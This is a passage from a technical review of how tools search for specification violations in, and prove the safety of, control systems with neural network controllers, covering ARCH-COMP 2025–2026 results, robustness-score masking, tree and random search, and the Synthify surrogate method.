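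The models are small from a tester's point of view. Each takes one or two input signals between 0 and 1, and a run lasts 24 seconds. The inputs can change only once every six seconds, so each signal takes at most four values in a run, and a test is a list of four or eight numbers.

Four tools reported results on most of the models. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten in 2025.

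| Model | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | FlexiFal | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| SB3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| SB4 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| SB5 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 2 |

Every zero in this table is a miss, because another tool found a violation in the same model. SB1 requires the output to stay below 20 for the whole run. ForeSee found no violation of it in ten attempts, even though Deyun Lyu, who proposed the models, is on the ForeSee team. A violation can be hard to find even when the requirement is simple and the input is a short list of numbers.

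The scores are less useful for comparing the tools. FlexiFal's successful runs took an average of 7,000 simulations on SB1, 4,250 on SB4 and 4,000 on SB5, although the competition limit was 1,500. ATheNA combined the robustness score with a second score that its team wrote by hand after studying each model. Its successes show that violations exist, but not what the tool would find without the handwritten score.

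No tool found a violation in SB2 in either 2025 or 2026. Its requirement is

always[0, 18] (b > 90 or eventually[0, 6] (b < 50))

where b is the model's output. To violate it, the output must be at or below 90 at some moment in the first 18 seconds and then stay at or above 50 for the next six. For SB2, the ATheNA team steered the search towards inputs that start near 0.35 and drop to 0 after six seconds, and the tool still failed in all ten runs.

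Khandait and colleagues describe SB2 as an interesting challenge for future competitions, but their results do not show that it has a violation. A trained network approximates its data, so it may not reproduce an intended failure exactly. A shift of a few units in the output could remove the failure. Until someone finds an input that breaks SB2, its zeros are as ambiguous as any other system's. The generator would settle the question if it also supplied a violating input for each finished model and someone confirmed the violation by simulation.

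The SB models also differ from the systems that engineers want to test because each is a single network that stands in for the whole system, with no separate controller and plant. Engineers can use them to measure how well a tool searches, but a learned controller in a closed loop may cause different difficulties.

### Faults planted in the training program

Another way to create known answers is to plant faults. In ordinary *mutation testing*, programmers add a small deliberate error to a program, creating a *mutant*, and check whether their tests detect the error. If many mutants pass all the tests, the tests are weak.

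A learned controller has no lines of control law in which to plant an error, so testers can plant one in the program that trains it. In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) searched software repositories for real faults in reinforcement learning programs and sorted them into a taxonomy. From these faults they derived *mutation operators*, rules that each introduce one kind of fault, and built them into a tool. They started from real faults because mutation testing is most informative when the planted errors resemble those that developers make.

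For cruise control, a tester might remove the reward's penalty for following too closely and train a new network. This mutant controller would probably keep too short a gap. The tester could then run the same falsification tool on the original and the mutant and see whether the results differ.

With this method, the tester knows that the training program has a fault, but not whether the resulting controller violates its specification. Some faults may only slow training, and the finished network could still keep a safe distance. A falsification rate of zero on such a mutant would then be correct. The original controller may also have violations that nobody planted.

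Two networks from the same training program can behave differently because they started from different random weights, so a tester has to train several copies with and without the fault before attributing a difference to it. A drastic fault may produce a controller that fails on the first random input, as the learned parking controllers did in the 2022 benchmark, and any tool would find that violation. To measure what searches miss, testers need faults that cause violations only in unusual situations, along with a confirmed counterexample for each.

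### Proof by reachability analysis

Planted faults and generated models can supply systems that have violations. To establish that a controller has none, engineers need a proof. *Reachability analysis* attempts one by calculating with whole sets of states instead of single simulations. For a learned controller it proceeds as follows:

1. Define the set of all permitted starting states, for example every combination of gap and speeds within certain ranges.
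2. Calculate a set that contains every command the network could output for those states.
3. Calculate a set that contains every state the plant could reach by the next command, given any of those starting states and commands.
4. Check whether any state on the way is unsafe.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new set of states until the time limit of the requirement.

If no set contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for every starting state in step 1, including the infinitely many that nobody simulated.

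In step 2, the tool works through the network one layer at a time. For example, a neuron might compute 2a − b from two inputs, a and b, and replace any negative result with zero. If a lies between 1 and 2 and b lies between 0 and 3, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 4, and the neuron's output lies between 0 and 4. The tool does this for every neuron in the layer and uses the resulting ranges as the input ranges for the next layer.

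#### Why the sets grow too large

Exact sets are usually too complicated to calculate, so the tools use simpler shapes that are guaranteed to contain them. This is called *over-approximation*. The proof remains valid because if the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact set. But the tools carry the extra states into the next step, so the error can accumulate.

A simple system shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the state is a single number x, the controller outputs u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u, so each step halves x. If x starts between 1 and 2, it must lie between 0.5 and 1 after one step.

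A tool that stores only separate ranges for x and u gets a different answer. With x between 1 and 2 and u between −1 and −0.5, it calculates that x + u lies between 0 and 1.5. The lower end combines x = 1 with u = −1, a command the controller gives only when x = 2. After the second step, the calculated range is −0.75 to 1.5. After ten steps, it is about 58 units wide, although the true range is narrower than 0.001.

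Better tools reduce this error by keeping track of how the command depends on the state. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes several of their approaches. CROWN-Reach encloses the network's output between linear functions of its input, which would give the exact answer in the example above. CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes*, shapes that can be curved and preserve relations between quantities. Neither removes the error completely when the network and the plant are nonlinear.

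Tools can also split the starting set into smaller pieces and analyse each one separately, because the approximation is tighter on a small set. The computing time rises quickly with the number of dimensions. For a neural network that flies a quadrotor drone, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds.

#### What "unknown" means

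The analysis has three possible verdicts. *Verified* means the calculated sets satisfy the requirement. *Falsified* means the tool has found an actual run that violates it. CORA, for example, first runs random simulations. If one violates the requirement, CORA recalculates that run with sets to rule out rounding errors in the simulation as the cause.

*Unknown* means that the tool found neither a proof nor a violating run. The calculated set includes unsafe states or states outside the required region, but the system may never reach any of those states. An unknown verdict is therefore not evidence that the controller is unsafe. JuliaReach returned "unknown" for the quadrotor controller that CORA and CROWN-Reach verified. It could complete the proof only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume. For one double-pendulum controller,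 CORA returned "unknown", while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach produced proofs.

### The 2026 results for neural network controllers

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for proving properties of systems with neural network controllers, called AINNCS (Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems). In 2026, four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, some of which have several versions. Sasaki and colleagues' results tables contain these verdicts:

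| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The totals differ because not every tool attempted every version. CORA's 14 proofs include one for a reduced starting set. The immrax row uses the figures from the results table, although the accompanying text describes one of its two falsified tasks as verified.

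The four tools reached essentially the same verdicts as in 2025, when a fifth tool, NNV, also took part, according to EasyChair's *ARCH25*, a page of abstracts. Progress was mainly in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its double pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

No tool fully settled two of the benchmarks. In one, a spacecraft approaches another and must stay below a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. Its controller was trained by reinforcement learning and has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the set of reachable states it calculated grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach produced a proof only after the range of starting speeds was halved in both directions. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear requirement.

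In the other unsettled benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the tool has to pass its set through the network and plant 500 times. CORA completed the proof for starting ranges 40 per cent as wide as the originals, or less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

These systems are small. None of the networks has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest numbers of inputs and outputs, 12 and 6, are both in a model of an aeroplane. Many of the controllers learned by imitating an existing controller rather than by reinforcement learning. Researchers can analyse larger networks in isolation, but in a closed loop the approximation error passes through the network and the plant again at every step.

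The way developers train a controller can make it easier to verify. One benchmark has two versions of a network that steers a robot around an obstacle. Developers trained the first in the standard way, on individual states, and the second on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

#### How far a proof extends

All four tools verified an adaptive cruise control system, whose network has five layers of 20 neurons, in less than four seconds each. The result is a proof, but it covers a much narrower situation than the searches in the 2022 benchmark. The cars start between 79 and 100 metres apart, the lead car brakes in one prescribed way, and the requirement lasts five seconds. In the 2022 benchmark, the tester could vary the lead car's acceleration throughout a 50-second run. The proof does not rule out a violation that needs the lead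 car to speed up and then brake twice.

A proof also depends on how the tool models the control loop. Most of the tools model the network as issuing a new command at fixed intervals and holding it constant in between, while immrax models it as reacting continuously. For a single pendulum, the other three tools verified the controller, but immrax found a run that violates the requirement. Both results can be correct because the tools analyzed different systems.

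Verified controllers are still useful for judging falsification tools. Within the conditions of the proof, finding nothing is the correct result, and a reported violation would reveal an error in the tool or in one of the models. The falsified controllers are less useful because most of their violations were easy to find, so finding them doesn't show that a tool can find rare ones. For the aeroplane, JuliaReach found a violation within seven commands by starting from the highest permitted value in every dimension. CROWN-Reach found the violations in an aircraft collision-avoidance system by random simulation.

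## Why can a search guided only by outputs fail to find a violation?

One simulated drive produces a vehicle speed, an engine speed and a gear for every moment, and a falsification tool reduces these to a single robustness score. A search guided by this score works well when small changes to the input lower it step by step until it is negative. The search can fail when the score stays the same whatever input it tries, when the score jumps, or when the score settles at a low but positive value.

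Researchers have studied these failures mostly on traditional systems, especially the car with an automatic transmission. Their experiments show how the score can mislead a search, but not whether this happens more often with learned controllers.

### Flat regions and jumps

Some parts of an input can't affect the score. In the transmission example, the speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds, and seven throttle values describe a 50-second run. The last two values shape the throttle signal only after the 25th second, so changing them doesn't change the score.

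Requirements about gears create much larger flat regions. Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, tested the requirement that a car's speed must be above 40 whenever it is in fourth gear. (A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, such as gear changes.) A run that never reaches fourth gear satisfies this requirement trivially and gets an infinite score. Because all such runs have the same score, the scores can't guide the search until it happens to reach fourth gear, when the score becomes finite.

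On a requirement for fourth gear, CMA-ES found a violation in 6 of 50 searches and uniform random sampling in 49, with 300 simulations allowed per search. On a similar requirement for third gear, both succeeded every time, and CMA-ES needed an average of 13 simulations against 41 for random sampling. Ernst and colleagues attribute the poor result in fourth gear to CMA-ES rarely reaching that gear by chance. CMA-ES uses differences in score to decide where to search next, but in this case almost no candidate scored better than another.

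Treating the gear as a number from 1 to 4 doesn't solve the problem, because the number still changes only in steps. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (Ernst and Fejlek, 2024) reports tests of a requirement that forbids three events in sequence: a speed above 50 in the first ten seconds, first gear in the next ten, and fourth gear in the ten after that. CMA-ES found no violation in ten runs. On requirements of this kind it usually stopped almost immediately, because neighbouring inputs had identical scores. A simpler hill-climbing method found a violation in six of ten runs. It makes a random change to the input and keeps the change unless the score rises, so it can keep moving through inputs with identical scores.

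*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) describes the score as generally limited to continuous signals for this reason. If a system's outputs vary continuously with its input, so does the score, because the minimum or maximum of continuous quantities is also continuous. Jumps in the score come from switching inside the system or from true-or-false conditions in the formula.

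### How one signal hides another

Suppose a car must keep its speed below 120 and its engine speed below 4,750 revolutions per minute. The score of an "and" is the smaller of the two margins:

| Peak speed | Peak engine speed | Speed margin | Engine margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 4,000 | 10 | 750 | 10 |
| 110 | 4,700 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,735 | 20 | 15 | 15 |

Between the first run and the second, the engine comes much closer to its limit, but the score doesn't change. In the third run it comes even closer, and the score gets worse. A search that starts from the first run therefore follows the road speed and discards progress on the engine speed, although breaking either limit would violate the specification.

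*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) calls this the *scale problem*. It also affects "or", where the score is the larger of the two margins and the smaller one has no effect. For example, suppose the road speed must be above 20 whenever the engine speed is above 4,000. In STL this means "the engine speed is at most 4,000, or the road speed is above 20". At an engine speed of 2,000 and a road speed of 30, the margins are 2,000 and 10, so the score is 2,000. The road speed does not affect the score until the engine speed is within 10 revolutions per minute of the threshold. According to the paper, most industrial requirements have this form, in which a trigger requires a response.

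The margin also depends on the units. If the engineer measures engine speed in revolutions per hour, the margin of 2,000 becomes 120,000, although the car behaves the same.

Dividing each margin in the table above by its limit would give the first run a score of 0.083 and the second 0.011, so the search would detect the change in engine speed. But choosing suitable scales requires knowledge of the system, and a minimum still reflects only one signal at a time. Zhang and colleagues also considered replacing the minimum and maximum with multiplication and addition, and concluded that this doesn't remove the scale problem.

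The same rules also hide what happens at some moments in a run. In the cruise control example, the score is the smallest margin, so a run with margins of 6.0, 2.5, 0.8 and 1.9 metres scores 0.8. If a new input lowers the last margin to 0.9, the ego car comes dangerously close twice instead of once, but the score is still 0.8.

Ernst and Fejlek measured the effect of masking. They began with a requirement that whenever the engine speed reaches 4,770, it must stay above 1,000 for the next second. CMA-ES, with 2,500 simulations per run, found a violation in 12 of 50 runs. They then used "and" to add a second condition, about road speed. Every input that violates the original requirement also violates the longer one, because both conditions must hold. Yet CMA-ES now found no violation in any of the 50 runs. The margins for road speed are in the tens and those for engine speed are usually in the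 hundreds or thousands, so the score mostly reflected road speed.

This is good evidence that masking alone can cause a miss, since the car, the algorithm and the original violations were the same. The size of the effect is less certain, because elsewhere in the same paper CMA-ES succeeded on the original requirement in 6 of 10 runs, a much higher rate than 12 of 50.

### Local minima

*Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst et al., 2018) includes a requirement designed to show how a search gets stuck. In a 30-second run, a car's speed must either stay below 100 for the first 29 seconds or stay above 65 during the last second. To violate this requirement, the car has to reach 100 within the first 29 seconds and then brake so that its speed is 65 or less at some point in the last second.

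The score is the larger of two margins: 100 minus the peak speed, and the final speed minus 65. Suppose a search has found a run at a steady speed of 82.5 and tries some changes:

| Change | Peak speed | Final speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
| More throttle early on | 90 | 88 | 23 |
| More braking at the end | 82.5 | 70 | 17.5 |
| Both | 90 | 70 | 10 |

More throttle alone makes the score worse, because the car carries its extra speed to the end of the run. More braking alone changes nothing. Only the combination helps, so a search that changes only one of them at a time will not find it.

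In the experiments, CMA-ES found a violation of this requirement in 4 of 10 runs. Global Nelder-Mead, simulated annealing and uniform random sampling found none.

### Following one part of the formula at a time

The scale problem arises when a tool merges several margins into one score, so one remedy is to keep the margins separate. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues did this by treating the parts of a formula as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must divide the available plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Each part of the formula is a machine, and a play is an attempt to lower the score of that part alone.

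The payout can't be the score itself, or the scale problem would return. Zhang and colleagues use the *hill-climbing gain*:

gain = (highest score so far − latest score) / highest score so far

If the speed margin has fallen from 20 to 10, its gain is 0.5, and if the engine margin has fallen from 1,000 to 750, its gain is 0.25. Measured in revolutions per hour, the engine margin would fall from 60,000 to 45,000, but its gain would still be 0.25.

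The experiments used two standard rules for choosing the next part. One usually takes the part with the best gain and occasionally picks at random. The other adds a bonus to each part's gain, with a larger bonus for parts the search has tried less often.

When a specification joins two parts with "and", the method can work on each part separately, because violating either is enough. When the parts are joined with "or", both must be violated at the same moment, so the method scores one part only while the other is already violated. In the engine example, it would score the road speed only while the engine speed is above 4,000. This works only if the search can easily violate each part on its own, as Zhang and colleagues found it could in many of their test cases.

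In a test of the method, rescaling one output by factors from a hundredth to a thousand made almost no difference to the results. The method also did better than Breach on the original benchmarks, where the scale problem is mild.

ForeSee also separates the parts of a formula, scoring some numerically and evaluating the rest only as true or false, according to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues. A tree search over the formula's structure chooses which parts to score, and a numerical optimiser then looks for an input. In the example with two speed limits, one branch of the tree would score only the engine speed, so a change from 4,000 to 4,700 would count as progress.

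We can't tell from the competition results how much this scoring helps, because ForeSee also differs from its competitors in other ways. Better scoring of combined requirements also can't solve every search problem. The requirement for the generated model SB1 limits only one signal, so no other signal could have hidden a violation, and ForeSee's misses there must have another cause.

### Searching a tree of inputs

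The 2018 method of Zhang and colleagues leaves the score unchanged and forces the search to spread out. It divides a run into five time segments. For each segment, it splits the throttle range into three parts and the brake range into five, which gives 15 combinations. The search chooses a combination for each segment in turn, tracing a path through a tree with more than 800,000 possible nodes.

The search has two layers. The upper layer, *Monte Carlo tree search*, chooses a region for some of the segments. The lower layer runs an ordinary optimiser such as CMA-ES for 5 to 15 seconds within those regions and returns the lowest score it found. The upper layer rates each region by

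(1 − R/M) + c √(2 ln N / n)

where R is the lowest score found in the region, M is the highest value of R in the tree, n is the number of visits to the region, and N is the number of visits to the node above it. The first term favours regions with low scores, and the second favours regions that the search has seldom visited. The constant c sets the balance. After 20 to 40 visits, the optimiser makes a longer final attempt in the most promising regions.

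The table shows how many searches out of ten succeeded. The last column shows results for the basic version of the tree search with CMA-ES as its lower layer.

| Requirement | Uniform random | CMA-ES | Global Nelder-Mead | Simulated annealing | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Speed at least 20 in third gear | 10 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Speed must not stay between 53 and 57 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
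| Speed below 100, or above 65 at the end | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| No sudden drop in engine speed | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Fuel ratio within 5% of its reference | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fuel ratio never off by over 1% for 4 seconds | 10 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Free-floating robot must miss its target | 4 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

The tree search did at least as well as CMA-ES alone on every requirement, but it was slower on some of the hard ones. On the requirement about reaching 100 and then braking, its successful searches took 787 seconds on average, compared with 209 for CMA-ES alone. Zhang and colleagues chose the tree search's settings for their good results on these requirements, so it may do less well on new ones.

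### Exploring outputs instead of lowering the score

Spreading inputs evenly doesn't guarantee a variety of behaviour, because many different throttle signals can produce almost the same drive. The method of Ernst and Fejlek therefore looks for runs with new outputs, and uses the specification only to check whether a run is a violation. It works as follows:

1. Choose one, two or three random target points, each consisting of a moment in time and an output value, such as a speed of 90 at the twelfth second.
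2. Among all stored runs, find the one whose output passes closest to the targets.
3. Change that run's input at random and simulate the result.
4. Store the new run and repeat.

A run with unusual outputs is the closest match for many possible targets, so the method selects it more often. This preference for isolated runs is the *Voronoi bias* in the paper's title. Some targets lie slightly outside the range of outputs seen so far, which pushes the search outwards.

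The idea comes from robot motion planning, where a similar algorithm grows a tree of reachable positions, but that algorithm did badly at falsification. One requirement, for example, could be violated only if the output rose above 6 and later fell below −6, or the reverse. The planning algorithm found no such run in ten attempts, because once it had reached a region by one route, it rarely tried another. The new method uses up to three targets, so it can favour runs based on their whole trajectory, and it found a violation in all ten attempts.

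Ernst and Fejlek also tested a version that picks stored runs uniformly at random instead of preferring those with unusual outputs. On 40 requirements for the automatic transmission, with ten attempts each, the number of successes fell from 385 to 323. On 18 requirements for five cars driving in a line, it fell from 175 of 180 to 117. Both versions change the inputs in the same way, so the difference comes from the preference for unusual outputs.

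The user still has to decide which outputs to explore. With a single target, exploring by speed gave 376 successes on the transmission, and exploring by engine speed gave 341. Ernst and Fejlek chose speed for their main experiments after these trials on the same requirements. An engineer testing a new system wouldn't have such results to guide the choice.

### Does guidance beat chance?

In the table of eight requirements above, uniform random sampling, which ignores the score, succeeded in 41 of 80 searches. Two of the three standard guided algorithms did worse, with Global Nelder-Mead succeeding in 30 and simulated annealing in 25. The third, CMA-ES, succeeded in 56. On the stricter fuel requirement, random sampling beat every guided method, including the tree search.

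Uniform sampling is a weak form of random search, however, because it seldom produces simple inputs such as full throttle throughout, which often cause violations. Ernst and colleagues designed a method that tries simple inputs first, holding extreme values such as full or no throttle and full or no brake for long periods. As it exhausts these, it becomes more likely to try intermediate values and shorter segments. When it builds on an earlier input, it sometimes selects one with a low score.

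With a limit of 300 simulations per search, this method succeeded in all 350 searches, while CMA-ES succeeded in 296 and uniform random sampling in 214. On one fuel-control requirement, it needed an average of 3.9 simulations, compared with 121 for successful CMA-ES searches.

In *Falsification of Hybrid Systems Using Adaptive Probabilistic Search* (2021), Ernst and colleagues found that a fully randomised version of their method performed as well as the one that used the score. The method's success had come mainly from the order in which it tried inputs. This didn't support their 2018 claim that using the lowest score was typically much more effective than choosing entirely at random. They proposed the randomised version as a new baseline for falsification and concluded that the field needed benchmarks that better distinguish between methods.

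Ernst and Fejlek later compared a similar sampler, which they call nonuniform random sampling, with several guided algorithms. One of these, differential evolution, makes new candidates by combining differences between existing ones. The simple integrator is a toy system in which the input sets how fast the output rises or falls. The table shows how many searches succeeded.

| Method | Uses the score | Simple integrator (of 160) | Transmission (of 400) | Five cars (of 180) |
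|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | No | 34 | 237 | 36 |
| Nonuniform random | No | 147 | 359 | 179 |
| Output exploration | No | 143 | 385 | 175 |
| Hill climbing | Yes | 160 | 382 | 129 |
| CMA-ES | Yes | 157 | 367 | 98 |
| Differential evolution | Yes | 158 | 345 | 108 |

On the five cars, nonuniform random sampling found nearly every violation, while the best guided algorithm missed more than a quarter. On the integrator, guidance clearly helped. Hill climbing succeeded every time and used about 2,900 simulations for all 16 requirements, while the methods that ignore the score had 20,000. On the transmission, the simulation counts were closer. Hill climbing used about 12,700 for all 40 requirements, and the unguided methods shared 10,000.

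Nonuniform sampling found no violation of the requirement about a sudden drop from an engine speed of 4,770, even with 10,000 simulations, because the input that violates it is not simple. Hill climbing found a violation in 8 of 10 runs with at most 2,500 simulations. An engineer could reasonably run the nonuniform sampler first, then use a guided search on the requirements for which it found no violation.

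Many standard benchmarks are still too easy to show much about how well guidance works. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list results for 21 requirements from the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. Uniform random sampling found a violation in every run on 12 of them, so a guided tool can improve on those results only by being faster. A small change to a requirement can make the test much more informative. For the magnet controller, random sampling always found a violation under the stricter tolerance, after 39 simulations on average, but never found one under the looser tolerance.

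### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, applies when every way of assigning scores to inputs is equally likely. If there are 1,000 possible inputs, for example, the scores of the first 50 tested give no information about the score of the 51st. Any algorithm that never repeats an input therefore has the same chance of finding a violation next, whether it uses the earlier scores or ignores them.

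In real control systems, however, the score for one input does carry information about the scores for similar inputs. Slightly more throttle, for example, usually produces a slightly higher speed. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that guided search is no better than chance on cars or power plants. It also doesn't rule out an algorithm that does best on all the systems engineers care about, since these are a tiny and unusual fraction of all possible problems.

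The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a search algorithm's advantage must come from assumptions that suit the problem. CMA-ES does well when lower scores lead towards a violation, and nonuniform sampling does well when violating inputs are simple. Ernst and colleagues cite the theorem to argue that powerful general-purpose optimisers are not necessarily the best choice for falsification. The theorem applies equally to traditional and learned controllers, so it can't explain a difference between them.

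### Is the score a worse guide for learned controllers?

Yusuf and Gaaloul attribute their searches' lower success on learned controllers to the complexity these controllers add. A network's commands might depend on its measurements in such a complicated way that the score guides the search poorly. This is plausible but still a conjecture, because none of the experiments above compared the scores of a learned and a traditional controller on the same plant.

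It is unclear in theory whether a learned controller is harder to search than a traditional one. Most networks used for control compute continuous functions, so a small enough change in the measurements changes the command only slightly. If the plant also responds continuously, and the formula contains no true-or-false conditions, the score has no jumps. A traditional controller that switches between modes can produce jumps, so a learned controller might be easier to search in this respect.

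A continuous function can still be very steep, and it can rise and fall many times between two inputs, which could create many local minima. Many networks squeeze their output into a permitted range. Near the ends of that range, the command hardly changes with the measurements, so the score may be almost flat. A network that chooses from a fixed list of commands can switch between them as abruptly as a gearbox changes gear.

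The 2022 benchmark by Song and colleagues compared both kinds of controller on the same plants, but its results don't isolate the effect of the score's quality. Its clearest miss was on the PPO fuel controller, but Global Nelder-Mead succeeded there in all 30 runs, after only about seven simulations on average. So few simulations gave it little chance to follow the score downhill, so it may have succeeded mainly because of where it started.

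This reading fits a 2018 observation by Zhang and colleagues that Breach's version of Global Nelder-Mead takes its starting points from a fixed, evenly spread sequence instead of drawing them at random. Repeated runs can then be nearly identical, which would explain why the algorithm so often succeeds in all runs or in none. In 2022 it succeeded in 25 of 30 runs on one cruise controller, so those runs weren't exact copies. But 30 successes in 30 runs may still be much weaker evidence than 30 independent successes.

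Comparing guided search with random sampling is a better way to tell whether the score helps. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on learned robot-arm controllers, one guided algorithm did best overall and another did badly. Results for traditional systems are similarly mixed.

Four of the 21 competition requirements are for systems with neural network controllers, three for the magnet and one for the steam condenser. Uniform random sampling found violations of only one of these four, compared with 14 of the other 17. Violations of the remaining three were evidently rare among random inputs, but that depends on how strict each requirement is, and it doesn't show that the score was misleading. FReaK, which searches using a surrogate, found violations of all four in every run.

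A direct test would run both kinds of controller on the same plant with the same requirement. Researchers could simulate many pairs of neighbouring inputs for each controller and count how often the score stays flat or jumps. They could also start many simple descents from random inputs and record how many end at a positive score. If the learned controller did worse on these measures across several plants, that would support the conjecture.

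## Do faster models and extra knowledge help the search?

A falsification tool has to simulate every input it tries, and the controller computes a new command at each step of the simulation. A PID controller needs a few multiplications per command, while a network with three layers of a few hundred neurons needs more than 100,000. Shi and colleagues report that the networks in one published collection of learned controllers took 4 to 50 times as long to run as linear controllers.

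One system in the collection steers a car along a road at constant speed. Shi and colleagues ran 50 searches on it with PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo. The network controller took 409 seconds of the running time, the plant 74 and the search algorithm 36. A faster controller could speed up these searches by a factor of at most 4.7, because the plant and the algorithm would still take 110 seconds.

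A *surrogate* is a model that takes less computation to run and replaces the controller, or the whole system, during the search. If it makes each simulation four times faster, a tool can try four times as many inputs in the same time. But a surrogate never behaves exactly like the original, and its errors can misdirect the search.

If a surrogate for the cruise control network brakes slightly too late, the search may find an input that brings the cars too close with the surrogate but not with the real network. One simulation with the real network is enough to expose this false alarm. If the surrogate brakes slightly too early, an input that causes a real violation can look safe. A tool that checks only the inputs that fail on the surrogate will never try that input on the real system.

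### A short program in place of the network

Synthify, the tool that Shi and colleagues built, replaces only the network and keeps the original plant. It works as follows:

1. Write a small program in which each command is a weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant.
2. Start with random weights, make 50 slightly altered copies, and compare each copy's commands with the network's. Shift the weights towards the copies that come closest, and repeat.
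3. Choose one requirement from the specification.
4. Search for a violation of it with simulated annealing, using the program as the controller.
5. Simulate any violation again with the real network. If it is real, report it. If it is a false alarm, use that input to correct the program's weights.

For the self-driving car, the whole program is one line:

steering = 0.207 × heading angle − 0.313 × distance from the centre line − 0.272

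This line replaces a network with 750 neurons.

Step 3 matters because engineers often join several requirements with "and". The self-driving car must keep its heading within 90 degrees of the road's direction and its distance from the centre line below 2 metres. Each limit applies on both sides, which makes four requirements. In 50 searches on the combined specification, PSY-TaLiRo found violations of only the two heading requirements.

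Synthify chooses requirements with an *epsilon-greedy* rule. With probability ε it picks one at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the lowest robustness score so far. Shi and colleagues set ε to 0.9, so nine choices in ten are random.

#### The test on eight systems

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo on eight systems whose controllers were trained with DDPG. They ran 50 searches per system with each tool and repeated the experiment ten times. Synthify succeeded in every search. The table shows PSY-TaLiRo's success rate and the time each tool took to find one violation.

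| System | PSY-TaLiRo's success rate | PSY-TaLiRo's time | Synthify's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 99.8% | 6.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Quadcopter | 99.0% | 8.3 s | 4.1 s |
| Oscillator | 99.0% | 6.8 s | 1.3 s |
| Self-driving car | 96.2% | 15.4 s | 5.5 s |
| Four-car platoon | 42.0% | 129.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Eight-car platoon | 0% | none found | not compared |
| Pendulum | 0% | none found | not compared |
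| Lane keeping | 0% | none found | not compared |

PSY-TaLiRo's average success rate was 54.5 per cent, so Synthify's 100 per cent is a relative improvement of 83.5 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the last four systems in the table.

Synthify also found a first violation 12.8 times faster on average, but this figure depends heavily on the four-car platoon. On the other four systems compared, it was about three times faster. The networks were at most 50 times slower than linear controllers, so a faster controller alone can't explain the 129-fold difference on the platoon. Synthify must also have needed fewer simulations there.

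Synthify also found a wider variety of violations, covering 83.9 per cent of the individual requirements on average, compared with 35.3 per cent for PSY-TaLiRo, a relative increase of 137.7 per cent.

#### Which component helped?

Shi and colleagues also ran Synthify with parts removed. Together with PSY-TaLiRo's results, these runs show what the program and the epsilon-greedy rule each contribute.

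| Controller in the search | Requirements | Success rate | Share of requirements violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | All together | 54.5% | 35.3% |
| Network | One at a time | 51.7% | 53.1% |
| Program | All together | 100% | 46.0% |
| Program | One at a time | 100% | 83.9% |

The program accounts for the whole rise in the success rate. The rule for choosing requirements adds variety, especially when the search also uses the program. Always choosing at random might work nearly as well as the rule. In a separate trial of different settings, random choice reached 83.3 per cent of the requirements and an ε of 0.9 reached 93.3 per cent. But the main experiment, also with an ε of 0.9, reached only 83.9 per cent, so the ten-point difference in the trial could be chance.

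Speed can't explain the higher success rate, because every version ran the same number of searches. The program may make the score easier for the search to follow, since its commands change in proportion to the measurements. It may also control the plant worse than the network does, so more inputs cause problems and some of those are real violations. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

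The programs were often poor copies of the networks. With all commands rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the program's command differed from the network's by 0.19 on average, which Shi and colleagues consider small. On the oscillator the difference was 0.40, more than the average of 0.33 between two numbers picked at random from that range. Yet the oscillator program caused no false alarms in 50 searches, while the quadcopter program, with a difference of 0.10, caused about six. An imprecise program is evidently good enough to find violations in these systems, and its average error is a poor predictor of how many false alarms it will cause.

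Correcting the program after false alarms also helped. Without this step, the success rate fell to 87.5 per cent.

The test does not show how well Synthify works when violations are rare. Shi and colleagues left out seven of the collection's 15 systems because earlier experiments had never found them violating a requirement. A surrogate that fails to reproduce a violation would do the most harm in those seven systems, because there may be few others to find.

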